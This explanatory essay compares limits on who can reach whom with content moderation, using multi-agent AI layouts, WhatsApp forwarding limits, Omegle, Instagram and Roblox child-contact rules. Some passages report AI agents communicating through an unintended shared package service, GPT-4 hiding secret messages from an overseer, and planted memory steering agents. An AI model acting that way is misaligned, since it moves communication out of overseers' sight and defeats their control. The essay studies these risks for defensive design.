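# How interaction topology shapes misuse and misalignment on online platforms and in AI systems

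## What interaction topology and output moderation are, and how to compare them

Interaction topology is the pattern of which participants in a system can send information to, read from or instruct which others, directly or through stored notes. The participants can be people, AI models or both. On a messaging app, it includes which strangers can write to a user, how many chats one person can forward a message to, and how large a group can be. In an AI system, it includes which documents a model reads, which other models it can instruct, and what it carries over from earlier conversations.

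In output moderation, a person or program checks individual messages, posts or model answers and blocks, removes or labels the harmful ones. This requires someone to decide what counts as harmful. A limit on group size requires no such decision and applies equally to a cake recipe and a false rumour.

Developers of AI systems have mostly begun with moderation. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, note that most work on defending teams of AI models still concerns input and output filters designed for a single model. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, call such controls "pointwise" because they govern how one model responds to one input, not what several models do together. Their paper makes a conceptual case for topology and reports no experiments.

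Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a system, such as when a fraudster has a chatbot write his letters. Misalignment is harmful behaviour by an AI system that neither its developer nor its user intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) defines misalignment more narrowly, requiring that the system knowingly cause the harm. It classes unknowing harm as a "mistake", and harm that arises from interactions among many parties, with no single agent at fault, as a "structural risk". The broader definition is more useful for studying topology, because a factual error repeated by one AI model after another may do real damage even if none of them knows it is false. A system's surface is the set of points where misuse or misalignment can enter it or spread through it.

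### Who can reach whom

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes networks as nodes, such as people or organisations, and the connections between them. Each connection, or link, is a permitted path for a message or instruction from one participant to another. Links have a direction, so a celebrity's post can reach a million followers whose own posts she never sees. A hub is a participant with far more links than most others. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) modelled Twitter accounts with anywhere from no followers to more than 100 million.

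The smallest relevant arrangement is one user with one assistant, which can be drawn as two dots with an arrow in each direction. Only the user sees what the assistant writes, unless the user shares it.

In a group chat of ten people, each person's message reaches nine others, which makes ninety one-way links. An eleventh member adds twenty more. Groups are also connected to one another through people who belong to several. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) maps a network of 5,839 public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics, linking two groups whenever they had a member in common. In that network, 92.6% of the groups were connected to one another, either directly or through other groups. Group size is also a design choice. WhatsApp at that time allowed 256 members per group, while forums on Reddit, which had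 no such limit, reached about 100,000.

Agents that message other agents form a third arrangement. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as running code or sending email, and developers often run several as a team. Hagag and colleagues compare three common layouts. In a star, a central agent hands out the work and relays all messages between the others. In a chain, each agent receives the output of the one before it. In a mesh, agents message one another directly, with no agent in charge. Five agents need four connections for a star, four for a chain and ten for a full mesh. Although the star and the chain have the same number of connections, they can spread a bad instruction very differently. An instruction from the centre of the star reaches every other agent in one step, whereas one that starts with the last agent in the chain reaches no other agent.

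Persistent memory, the information an AI system keeps from one conversation and uses in later ones, adds a link from earlier conversations to later ones. A message from Monday's conversation can reach Thursday's without the user repeating it. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of attacks and defences, identify persistence as the strongest recent trend in attacks that start from a user's input. Text that somebody plants in an agent's memory can keep steering the agent after the original exchange has ended. Deleting the original message may then achieve little, because a copy survives in memory.

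Participants can also share this kind of memory. A shared store is a file system, cache, forum or memory that several participants can write to and read from, and it links them whether or not anyone intended it to. Suppose an engineer runs ten agents that have no way to message each other but all save their work in the same folder. When one agent writes a file and another finds and reads it, the first has communicated with the second. Any agent can reach any other this way, so the system has ninety one-way links, as many as the group chat, even though the engineer's diagram shows ten isolated agents. In May 2026, agents under test at OpenAI began communicating this way through an internal package service.

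Finding the links in a system therefore means checking, for each pair of participants, whether the first can change anything the second will later read. Listing the system's messaging features or checking each agent's access rules is not enough. Bisconti and colleagues point out that restricted information can leak through shared memory even when every model enforces its own limits, because several permitted fragments may together reconstruct the protected text.

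### Moderation, and training as a third remedy

Moderation includes human review of reported posts and classifiers, which are programs that score each answer for likely harm before the user sees it. It can cover a whole conversation instead of one message. All these forms depend on the harm being visible in the content under review.

Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an older language model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested how well the model could answer ten factual questions about the original article. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. A filter for harmful content would have found little to flag in any single version, because each was a news article in a slightly different voice. A shorter chain of rewrites would have preserved more of the facts, but so would a different kind of output check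 that compared each version with the original.

Training the model is a third remedy, and people easily mistake it for either of the others. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, a separate filter may have caught the answer, or developers may have trained the model to decline. The user sees much the same thing either way. Training can also resemble a change of topology. To defend against prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly treats text from an outside party as an instruction, developers may train an agent to ignore commands in web pages. The agent then behaves as if no link ran from the page's author to its decisions, but the link is still open, and a more cleverly written command may still influence the agent.

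One way to distinguish training, moderation and topology is to imagine replacing the model with an untrained one. A filter outside the model would still work and a missing link would still be missing, but any protection that came from training would be gone. Shah and colleagues plan for the possibility that training doesn't provide that protection. Their first line of defence is to train a model that does not pursue misaligned goals. Their second treats the model as an untrusted insider and relies on monitoring, which is similar to moderation, and access control, which is part of topology.

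Some measures involve both output moderation and interaction topology. A platform usually bans an account because of what it posted, but the ban removes all of the account's links, including those that carried harmless messages.

### A simple model of spread

When a harm spreads, epidemiology offers a way to compare a filter with a limit on links. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new recipients that each recipient passes a message or behaviour to. The message spreads to more people in each round if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2020), in *The COVID-19 social media infodemic*, applied the same threshold to five social platforms, counting people as infected once they started posting about the virus.

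For forwarded messages the simplest version has three factors:

R = q × n × g

Here q is the chance that a recipient forwards the message, n is the number of chats they forward it to, and g is the number of new readers in each chat. *Designing Policies for Truth* (2023) has a formula of the same form, in which the average number of onward shares equals the average number of friends times the chance of sharing with each.

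If one in ten readers forwards a message to twenty chats, and it reaches one new reader in each, R is 0.1 × 20 × 1 = 2. The table shows the effect of a filter that stops a share of the copies, and of a cap on how many chats a reader can forward the message to.

| Measure | Calculation | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 20 × 1 | 2 | Grows |
| Filter stops 40% of copies | 2 × 0.6 | 1.2 | Still grows |
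| Filter stops 60% of copies | 2 × 0.4 | 0.8 | Dies out |
| Cap of five chats | 0.1 × 5 × 1 | 0.5 | Dies out |
| Cap of five chats, ten new readers in each | 0.1 × 5 × 10 | 5 | Grows |

The weaker filter slows the message's spread but does not stop it. When R is 2, one initial reader leads to an average of about a thousand new readers in the tenth round of forwarding. When R is 1.2, that average is only about six, but it grows to about 237 by the thirtieth round and keeps rising. When R is below 1, the expected total number of readers is finite and equals 1/(1 − R), including the first reader, so the message reaches an average of two readers under the cap and five under the better filter.

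The arithmetic doesn't inherently favour changing the topology over filtering. A filter brings R below 1 if it stops more than 1 − 1/R of the copies, which is more than half for the first message. The cap of five works when each forward reaches one reader, but it fails with groups of ten because each forward reaches ten times as many people. In those groups, only a ban on forwarding would bring R below 1, since even a limit of one chat leaves it at exactly 1. The effects of the cap and the filter also multiply. In groups of ten without a cap, R is 20 and a filter has to catch more than 95% of copies. The cap lowers that threshold to 80%.

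### What the model leaves out

The formula's most serious omission is harm done within a single conversation, because R counts only onward recipients. If a chatbot gives one person workable instructions for a poison, or an adult grooms a child in a private chat, the harm is done even if nobody forwards anything and R is 0. A cap on forwarding does not help in such cases. Another change of topology might, such as a rule that stops the adult from contacting the child, but its benefit has to be estimated from evidence about that harm, because the formula would put it at zero.

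Averages also hide how much chains vary. In the worked example, nine chains in ten stop at once because the first reader does not forward the message, and the average of 2 comes entirely from the one reader in ten who forwards it to twenty chats. Hubs increase this variation. The value of g also falls as a message spreads, because later forwards increasingly reach people who have already seen it.

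Adding links also does not always raise R. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) prove that in a simple network the effect depends on how senders use the links. R rises with the number of links if every link carries the same amount of exposure, but it stays the same if each sender splits a fixed amount of communication among its recipients, because each extra link weakens the others. They tested the first case on six copies of the model grok-4.3, planting a false claim with one copy and giving each copy two, four or five links. On average, 0.667, 1.333 and 1.667 neighbours adopted the claim. This is a third of the neighbours each time, as a formula that multiplies the number of links by a constant adoption rate would predict. The results fit so closely partly because the experiment displayed a reliability figure for each source, and the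 model followed these figures in all 420 decisions. In the 12 tasks that they ran to the end, the claim spread no further with five links than with four.

Beliefs and habits may spread differently from forwarded messages. Bak-Coleman and colleagues distinguish re-sharing, which requires seeing only one post, from adopting a belief or behaviour, which often takes exposure to several people who already hold it. Measured values of R also call for caution because they depend on the method. From the same Twitter data, Cinelli and colleagues obtained a range of 1.65 to 2.06 with one method and 4.0 to 5.1 with a standard epidemic model. For Instagram, the epidemic model gave a figure above 100, which they call unrealistic. Such estimates may show whether a platform's R is above or below 1, but they are a poor guide to how far above 1 it is.

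Timing also matters. The filter in the table acts from the first copy, which real moderators seldom manage. Bak-Coleman and colleagues fitted a model to 454 bursts of misinformation on Twitter around the 2020 US election, comprising more than ten million posts, and simulated several remedies. Removing everything on a story within half an hour cut total posts by 93.8%, while doing so after four hours cut them by 55.6%. Slowing a story's spread by 10% after four hours, say by no longer recommending it, cut posts by 45.3% without deleting any. Either measure did much less when the platform acted on only a fifth of the stories. A package of modest steps that included both, along with account bans and prompts to think before sharing, cut posts by 53.3%. These simulated results have not been tested on the platform, and the model uses follower counts but not who follows whom. They suggest that a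 small early change to how a message spreads can reduce posts nearly as much as thorough but late removal.

### Four questions for every case

The obvious question about any measure is how much it reduced harm, and it is often the hardest to answer. Platforms tend to count messages, which are easier to count than injuries or frauds. They also change many things at once, so outsiders can rarely isolate the effect of one policy, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues complain. A fall in harm on one platform may also reflect displacement, the movement of harmful activity to another channel or platform after a restriction.

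Any reduction in harm has to be weighed against the legitimate use that people lose. Filters block some legitimate messages through false alarms. Limits on links hold back good messages along with bad ones even when they work perfectly, since corrections use the same links as rumours. Cinelli and colleagues found that posts from reliable and questionable news sources grew in step on each platform, which implies that a limit that ignores content would slow both. Niu and colleagues quantified this tradeoff for teams of agents. In their example, 32 agents, each right 65% of the time, check their answers by majority vote with their neighbours, and each needs 16 links to reach 90% accuracy. If agents adopt errors readily enough, an error will always grow in a network with that many links, so no layout can both reach that accuracy and contain errors.

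Limits on interaction and output filters can usefully be compared by how much effort a determined person or agent needs to get around them. Users post screenshots in place of links that a platform has blocked, or open new accounts after a ban. Agents without a message channel may find a shared store to communicate through. Both can also evade filters, mainly by rewording.

The last question is whether moderation could have detected the harm. End-to-end encryption hides messages from the platform that carries them. A harmful project may consist of requests that each look innocent. Agents can also hide messages inside ordinary text. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4, a model from 2023, got secret messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. When no filter could have detected the harm, a limit on links only has to work better than doing nothing or better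 training. That is much easier than outperforming a competent filter, which the limit must do when the harm is plainly visible in a single answer.

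## Limits on resharing at WhatsApp and Facebook

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so the company can't read them. According to *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025), WhatsApp limited how users could forward messages because it couldn't search for and delete the false rumours that had begun to spread on the app.

WhatsApp is therefore a good test of topology, because nobody was removing individual messages at the same time. The test is imperfect because the company also blocked spam accounts, labelled forwarded messages and ran a public education campaign over the same period, as WhatsApp vice-president Chris Daniels describes in *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil*.

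### From the whole address book to one chat

Before 2018, a WhatsApp user could forward a message to everyone in their address book. The first limits followed a series of mob killings in India, where false rumours on WhatsApp about child kidnappers led to more than two dozen deaths, according to Liu and colleagues. In July 2018, WhatsApp began testing a forwarding limit of 20 chats at once worldwide and five in India, where people forwarded more than in any other country. It extended the limit of five to all users in January 2019. On 7 April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, it added a limit of one chat at a time for "highly forwarded" messages, which had already passed through a chain of five or more chats.

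The official reasons had more to do with privacy than with harm. WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) presents the limits as a way to keep the app "a private messaging app". Daniels adds that some users felt overwhelmed by the volume of messages and that people worried about viral misinformation. The limits were also contested during Brazil's 2018 election campaign, when some politicians promised to fight to raise the limit from 20 recipients to 200, while other people wanted it lowered.

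To enforce the limit of one, WhatsApp has to track how many times a message has been forwarded without reading its contents. According to WABetaInfo, a site that follows changes to WhatsApp, each message carries a hidden counter that goes up by one with every forward but doesn't record who sent the message. When the counter reaches five, the app labels the message "Forwarded many times" and applies the stricter limit, whatever the message contains.

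### The company's figures

WhatsApp reported that its earlier limits cut forwards worldwide by 25%. After the limit of one, it announced a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages. The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020) reported this fall on 27 April, less than three weeks after the change.

Both figures measure the number of messages rather than harm, and neither has a comparison group. WhatsApp changed the rule for everyone at once, and the second change came in a month when the pandemic was also changing what people sent each other. The 25% is also an average over very different users. A limit of five makes no difference to someone who forwards a message to three chats, but it cuts the reach of someone who used to forward to a hundred by 95%. If the reduction had fallen evenly on all messages, it would have stopped growth only for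 those with a reproduction number below about 1.33. It probably fell most heavily on the people who forwarded most, which would make it more useful against viral messages than an even 25% cut.

The 70% drop is harder to interpret because it includes only messages that carry the label. A user who saves a picture and sends it as a new message creates a copy with no label, so some of the drop may reflect pictures that kept spreading without being counted.

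The limit of one seems to have restricted little legitimate use by volume. In *WhatsApp Explorer*, Garimella and Chauchard (2024) found that only about 1% of the messages donated by users in India and Brazil were highly forwarded, and so subject to the limit. Most of the restricted material was harmless, though. Liu and colleagues had a professional fact-checker label about 2,000 highly forwarded items from northern India. The fact-checker classed 1,149 as ordinary content such as greetings, advertisements, news and religious messages, nearly twice the 628 classed as harmful (401 as misinformation, 116 as propaganda and 111 as hate speech).

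A limit that ignores content could still restrict harmful messages more than others if they spread differently, and Liu and colleagues found some evidence that they do. They collected more than five million messages from 5,953 groups and reconstructed how items moved between them. In their model, each group that received misinformation passed it to an average of 3.68 others, compared with 3.47 for ordinary viral content. Its forwarding chains were also slightly longer. These small differences compound at each step, so the researchers estimate that harmful messages reached nearly twice as many people as ordinary viral ones.

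A second, larger estimate, that harmful messages reach about five times as many people as normal ones, rests on a less fair comparison. The fact-checker looked for harmful messages only among items that had already gone viral, whereas the normal messages included some that had hardly spread. Both estimates rely on a sample of roughly 2% of groups and assume that messages spread in a regular tree. The data come from 2023 and 2024, so harmful messages reached more people than ordinary ones even with all the forwarding limits in force.

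### Simulating the limits

de Freitas Melo and colleagues tested the limits of 20 and five in a simulation, before the limit of one existed. They ran an epidemic model on their network of 5,839 Indian groups and on similar networks of 414 groups in Brazil and 217 in Indonesia, which they had recorded around elections.

The model puts each user in one of three compartments. Susceptible users have not seen the message. Exposed users have received it in a group but have not shared it, and infected users are those who pass it on. A run starts with one infected user, chosen at random. Three numbers then control the spread:

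- α, the "virality", is the chance that an infected user shares the message in a given round.
- φ is the forwarding limit, the largest number of groups that the user can send it to.
- β is the chance that an exposed user becomes infected.

The researchers set α and β to 0.1 and compared limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups. WhatsApp allowed 256 recipients on a broadcast list, a separate feature for sending one message to many contacts. In other runs they varied α from 0.001 to 1.

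The message reached everyone in all three countries whatever the limit, and 60 rounds were enough to expose the whole network. Lower limits slowed its spread, typically tenfold and up to a hundredfold when the limit was five instead of 256. The most contagious messages still spread quickly with a limit of five.

The finding that limits delay a message but don't stop it follows partly from this model's assumptions. Infected users never lose interest, and each run continues until everyone is infected, so a limit above zero can only affect the timing. In a more informative set of runs, the message had a fixed lifetime. Under the limit of five, a message that circulated for 100 rounds still exposed more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 rounds infected nearly all of them.

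Whether a delay helps therefore depends on how quickly real messages stop circulating. About 80% of the images the researchers tracked disappeared within two days. In simulations with realistic waiting times between posts, the message reached 60% of users in the Indian network within 200 minutes in the fastest case. It took about two days to reach half of the users in Brazil, and more than two weeks to reach 80% in Indonesia, by which time most images would have disappeared. A limit that is adequate in one country could thus be nearly useless in another.

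*Activism and Misinformation on WhatsApp* (Melo, 2022), a doctoral thesis by the same lead researcher, extended the simulation and explained why limits of 20 and five often had similar effects. Most users in the Brazilian and Indonesian data belonged to five or fewer groups, so neither limit affected them. A limit of one slowed the spread substantially in every network, because many people belonged to at least two groups. The simulated limit of one applied to all messages, but WhatsApp's applies only to highly forwarded ones.

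Melo also ran the model on groups from Telegram, which allows up to 200,000 members in a group. The forwarding limit made little difference there to how fast users saw the message, because a single share could expose thousands of people. WhatsApp's cap on group size, 256 members at the time, was therefore also important in slowing viral rumours, even though the forwarding limits were the measure the company adopted for that purpose.

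All these simulations cover public political groups, where strangers meet and messages travel unusually fast. Daniels wrote that more than 90% of WhatsApp messages in Brazil were between two people and that most groups had about six members. Public groups may still matter more than their share of traffic suggests. Fabrício Benevenuto, who worked on the simulations, told Poynter (2019) that these groups form "a sort of backbone", because their activist members also pass on material from private groups.

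### How copies escape the limit

The one-chat forwarding limit works only if WhatsApp's counter detects that a message has spread widely. In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) tested this on about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil. They matched identical pictures, videos, audio files and documents, even when users had sent them separately, and reported that 59% of the duplicated content lacked the "Forwarded many times" label.

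The 59% figure applies only to shares of media files that had received the label at least once, not to all viral messages or all messages. Melo's thesis reports 136,924 such files, which users had shared 1,037,113 times in the monitored groups. Of those shares, 612,855 carried no label.

Many of those copies lacked the label because the counter is designed to measure the length of a single chain, not the total number of copies. If a user sends a picture to five chats and someone in each forwards it to five more, 30 chats have received it, but no copy is more than two steps from the start. Melo gives an example in which 19 shares of a file produce just one labelled message.

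Other copies lacked the label because a user had broken the chain. Anyone can save a picture and send it from the phone's gallery, which creates a new message with the counter at zero. Encryption prevents WhatsApp from seeing that the two files are the same. The 59% combines these copies with the ones early in a chain, so it does not measure deliberate evasion, but neither kind of copy is subject to the limit of one. Even among files shared more than a hundred times, 14% never received the label in the monitored groups, and only 31% had it on more than half of their copies.

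Getting round WhatsApp's forwarding limit takes a few taps and no technical skill, and people may do it without meaning to. An organised campaign can also use many accounts, because the limit applies to each user. Kansaon, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *From Fake News to Real Protests*, found widespread coordinated sharing of news in Brazilian WhatsApp groups. Coordinated accounts also used the groups to organise protests and attacks against election results. Forwarding limits are better suited to slowing people who share a rumour casually than to stopping people determined to spread it.

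### Effects on exposure and on belief

All the evidence so far concerns how far messages travel. Two field experiments asked what happens to people who see fewer of them.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, studied Facebook during the 2020 US election. For three months, they removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a randomly chosen subset of consenting users, who could still see what their friends wrote themselves. This restriction is much stronger than any of WhatsApp's limits.

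According to Guess and colleagues, users without reshares saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on partisan news less often. They also knew less about the news at the end of the study, which is a real drawback, although the researchers were unsure how far that result would generalise. Removing reshares had no detectable effect on political polarisation or on users' political opinions.

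Tiago Ventura and colleagues found a similar result on WhatsApp before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. They had some participants stop using images, videos and audio on the app, because these formats carry much of its misinformation. Those participants encountered significantly fewer of the false rumours circulating about the election, but they were no better at telling true claims from false ones and no less polarised.

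These results are evidence against the assumption that reducing forwarded rumours reduces the number of people who are misled. Both experiments lasted only a few weeks or months. That may be too short to change political views, which people may have formed over many years from many sources.

The experiments may also miss benefits of a limit that applies to everyone. They changed what individual participants saw while their friends carried on as before. A general limit also breaks the chains of reshares that run through each user, so it changes what reaches their friends and their friends' friends, which an experiment on scattered individuals can't measure.

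The other reason is that average political opinion is a poor measure of some of the harms that prompted the limits. A mob that kills a stranger over a kidnapping rumour may involve a few dozen people in one village who act within hours. Keeping the rumour from them could save a life without changing the average opinion of a country's voters. Neither experiment tested for such effects, and WhatsApp's figures don't show whether its limits prevented any killings.

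### Comparing the limits with removal

Instead of limiting resharing, a platform that can read its posts can find and remove harmful ones. In *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (2023), Philipp Schneider and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu modelled how much harm removal prevents when it comes late. They were assessing the European Union's Digital Services Act, which they took to allow 24 hours for removing flagged content.

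They used a self-exciting process, a model in which each share raises the chance of further shares for a while. Two quantities matter most. One is the reproduction number R, counted here in shares. The other is how quickly those shares arrive. In the simplest version of such a process, with R below 1, the proportion of future shares that removal prevents is

2^(−(1 − R) × d/h)

Here d is the delay before removal, and h is the time it takes for half of a post's direct shares to happen. The formula assumes that removal takes down every copy at once. The table applies the formula to a fast platform where h is 30 minutes.

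| R | Expected further shares without removal | Prevented by removal after 1 hour | After 4 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 6% | Almost none |
| 0.9 | 9 | 87% | 57% | 4% |
| 0.98 | 49 | 97% | 90% | 51% |

A post with a low R has usually stopped spreading before a moderator reaches it. A post with R close to 1 keeps spreading for many rounds of sharing, so even late removal prevents a large part of its spread. Schneider and Rizoiu therefore concluded that a 24-hour deadline can reduce harm from the most harmful content, even on a platform as fast as Twitter. Moderators with limited time would do best to start with the posts likely to spread furthest.

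By this calculation, removing a highly viral falsehood within four hours would cut its spread by more than half without affecting other messages, which a forwarding limit can't do. Removal therefore looks like the better first choice when a platform can read its posts and act within a few hours, and its moderators can recognise the falsehood. A forwarding limit is better when nobody can identify the falsehood in time.

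The two can also strengthen each other. If a measure made every reshare take ten times as long, h would rise from 30 minutes to five hours. For a post with R at 0.9, removal after 24 hours would then prevent 72% of further shares instead of 4%. Slowing a message helps much more when somebody can use the extra time. WhatsApp cannot remove the message, but fact-checkers can publish a correction. MIT Technology Review's *WhatsApp is limiting message forwarding to combat coronavirus misinformation* (2020) described giving fact-checkers this time as the idea behind the limit of one. When Melo added fact-checking to the epidemic model, even a small chance per round that a user would become immune kept the message from reaching everyone. That result is optimistic because it assumes that a person who has seen the correction never spreads the rumour again.

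Some moderation is also possible with encryption. Melo proposes that the app itself check content against a list of known falsehoods from fact-checkers and warn the user, without revealing the message to WhatsApp. The forwarding counter misses pictures that users save and send again, but software that matches pictures by their appearance could recognise them. It would recognise only rumours that a fact-checker had already examined, though. Melo cites earlier research in which such rumours made up just over 40% of the misinformation shared in WhatsApp groups.

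## Who can contact a child on Omegle, Instagram and Roblox

Forwarding limits can't stop grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them sexually, and filters have little evidence of it early on. A question about school or a joke about strict parents could come from a classmate. The message would be alarming if the sender were 38 and had sent it to forty other children, but the text would show neither fact. By the time he writes something plainly sexual or threatening, the child may already trust or fear him. C.A. Goldberg's *Omegle.com Shuts Down Forever*, a statement by lawyers for a woman abused from the age of 11, describes how the man quickly gained her trust, then obtained naked photos, then blackmailed her. Software that follows a whole conversation can detect grooming better than a filter on single messages, but only after some of the conversation has taken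 place.

### Omegle and the duty not to pair

Leif K-Brooks launched Omegle in 2009 as a website that paired strangers at random for one-to-one chats, so any user could be linked to any other. 404 Media quotes him as writing that Omegle's moderation "punched above its weight."

In 2014 Omegle paired an 11-year-old girl, identified in court papers as A.M., with Ryan Fordyce, a man in his late thirties. According to her complaint, he spent the next three years forcing her to send him sexual images, perform for him and his friends, and recruit other children for him to abuse. She sued Omegle in 2021.

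Omegle asked the court to dismiss the case under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law that protects websites from being held liable as the publisher of what their users say. It argued that A.M. was really complaining about a failure to police conversations, which is a publisher's job. In July 2022, federal judge Michael Mosman (2022) rejected that argument in *A.M. v. Omegle.com, LLC* for four claims about defective design, negligence and missing warnings.

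The immunity applies only if the defendant provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information at issue comes from someone else. Nobody disputed the first condition. On the second, Mosman considered what Omegle would have had to do to meet the duty A.M. said it owed her. It could have stopped matching minors with adults without reviewing, editing or removing any messages. On the third, he accepted her argument that the dangerous act was the pairing, which happened before the two users had exchanged any content.

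Mosman relied on *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 appeal brought by the parents of two boys who died in a car crash at more than 100 miles an hour. The parents blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, and the appeals court let them sue over the filter's design. Omegle cited *Doe v. Twitter*, in which a court had upheld immunity. Mosman thought the remedies differed, because Twitter would have had to stop users from posting abuse images, while Omegle only had to change its design and warnings.

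The legal scholar Eric Goldman objected, in Bloomberg Law's *Tech’s Online Content Shield Dented by Product Liability Claims*, that pairing by itself hurts nobody. If Omegle had matched adults with children but never let them communicate, nobody would have been injured, so the harm must come from the communication that Section 230 covers. He is right about how the injury happened, but Mosman's test concerned what the company had to do to prevent it, and under that test pairing people does differ from policing their words.

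It also changed what a victim had to prove. Another family sued Omegle on trafficking claims and lost on appeal because, as ABA Journal's *Tween's parents can't sue video chat service* reports, they had not plausibly alleged that the site actually knew about the trafficking. A company that doesn't watch its users' chats will seldom have that knowledge, and a claim about pairing doesn't require the victim to prove it.

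No court decided whether random pairing was a defect. Mosman let most of the case go forward again after A.M. amended her complaint, but the parties settled on 2 November 2023. K-Brooks closed the site within days, which A.M.'s lawyers say was a term of the settlement. In his farewell message, quoted in Connecticut Public's *Video chat site Omegle shuts down after 14 years* (2023), he admitted that people had used Omegle to commit "unspeakably heinous crimes".

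The fix Mosman described, keeping minors and adults apart, would have been hard to make on an anonymous site because Omegle would first have had to find out which users were children.

### Instagram's recommendations and message limits

Omegle paired users at random. Instagram recommends accounts to follow, and its recommendations were worse for children than random ones would have been. Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025) describes an internal report from June 2019 that the US Federal Trade Commission presented in its antitrust case against Meta, Instagram's owner. Meta used the word "groomers" for accounts it had identified as behaving in a predatory way towards children. Minors made up 27% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to groomers, compared with 7% of those it recommended to adults in general. Over three months, Instagram recommended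 two million minors' accounts to groomers.

The software was probably working normally. A system that recommends more of what people already look at will recommend children's accounts to a man who looks at children's accounts. Meta replied that the documents were old and out of context, and that it had begun work in 2018 to restrict recommendations for potentially suspicious adults. In that statement, it did not dispute the percentages.

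The number of these suggestions that led to contact is less certain. After Babel's *Meta’s Child Sex-Trafficking Problem*, an advocacy article, quotes a court filing in which 22% of such recommendations resulted in a follow request. Nearly two million minors were recommended at least once each, so that rate would mean some 400,000 requests in three months. However, the article dates the figures to 2023, while the very similar figures in the antitrust case are from 2019.

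Instagram's limits on contact came in stages:

- In 2021 it began restricting adults' ability to message minors who did not follow them.
- The same year it introduced software to identify adults who had shown suspicious behaviour, such as a teenager blocking them. It stopped these adults from finding, following or interacting with teenagers' accounts, and stopped recommending either group to the other.
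- In September 2024 it launched Teen Accounts, which are private by default and accept messages only from people the teenager is already connected to. Under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

The software that identifies suspicious adults uses their behaviour to decide which links to cut, so it can't act until a teenager has been harmed or has at least objected. The Teen Account default applies before either happens, but it only blocks messages from people the teenager isn't connected to. An adult who persuades a teenager to accept a follow request can then message them, so the limit is only as effective as the control over how connections form.

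The limits also work only if Instagram knows the user is a teenager. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told a jury in August 2026 that the company took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13 (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). A ten-year-old who claims to be 20 gets an adult account and is as exposed to strangers as an adult would be.

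Earlier, in September 2025, Béjar and Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research centre at New York University and Northeastern University, published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* with several child-safety groups. They tested 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers and found that eight worked as described, nine worked with limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer existed. Many of these features concern upsetting content or time spent on the app, so the total is not a failure rate for contact limits. Meta answered that the report misrepresented how its tools work, and that teenagers in Teen Accounts had experienced less unwanted contact. A reduction in unwanted contact is the kind of result that matters most here, but Meta was reporting on its own product.

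### Roblox's age bands

Roblox, a gaming platform that admits children from the age of five, can't keep adults and children on separate services, since both play the same games. Roblox (2025) announced that anyone who wanted to chat would have to pass an age check. Enforcement began in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands in December 2025 and extended to the rest of the world in January 2026. Software from Persona uses the device's camera to estimate the user's age from their face. Users aged 13 or over can show an identity document instead.

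The estimate places each user in an age group, and the group determines who they can talk to. In a 2026 letter to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, Roblox gave these limits for chat inside games:

| Age group | Can chat with, apart from trusted friends |
|---|---|
| Under 9 | Under-13s, but only if a parent turns chat on |
| 9–12 | Under-16s |
| 13–15 | Ages 9–17 |
| 16–17 | Ages 13–24 |
| 18 and over | Ages 16 and over |

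Unlike Instagram's default, this limit works in both directions, so a 12-year-old can't write to a 30-year-old either. The groups overlap so that friends a year or two apart can keep talking after one of them has a birthday. But the overlap also lets 16- and 17-year-olds talk with adults of up to 24, and with 13-year-olds, who can talk with nine-year-olds. An adult who gains control of a 16-year-old can therefore reach younger children through her. A.M. says Fordyce forced her to recruit other children.

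Who can contact a child depends on the accuracy of the age estimate. In tests by a British certification body, the software's average error for under-18s was 1.4 years. Matt Kaufman, Roblox's chief safety officer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it is accurate to within one or two years for people aged about five to 25, apart from some outliers.

An error of that size sounds small but matters a good deal near the edge of a group. Suppose the errors do follow a bell curve centred on the true age. An average error of 1.4 years then corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.4 × √(π/2), or about 1.75 years, which gives these rough odds:

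| True age | Chance of an estimate of 16 or over | Chance of an estimate of 18 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 12½ | 2% | 0.1% |
| 14½ | 20% | 2% |
| 15½ | 39% | 8% |

These are illustrations, since the real errors may be skewed or differ between groups of children. They suggest that the check is good at keeping a 12-year-old away from adults but poor at telling a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, and Roblox set its age boundary for contact with adults between those two ages.

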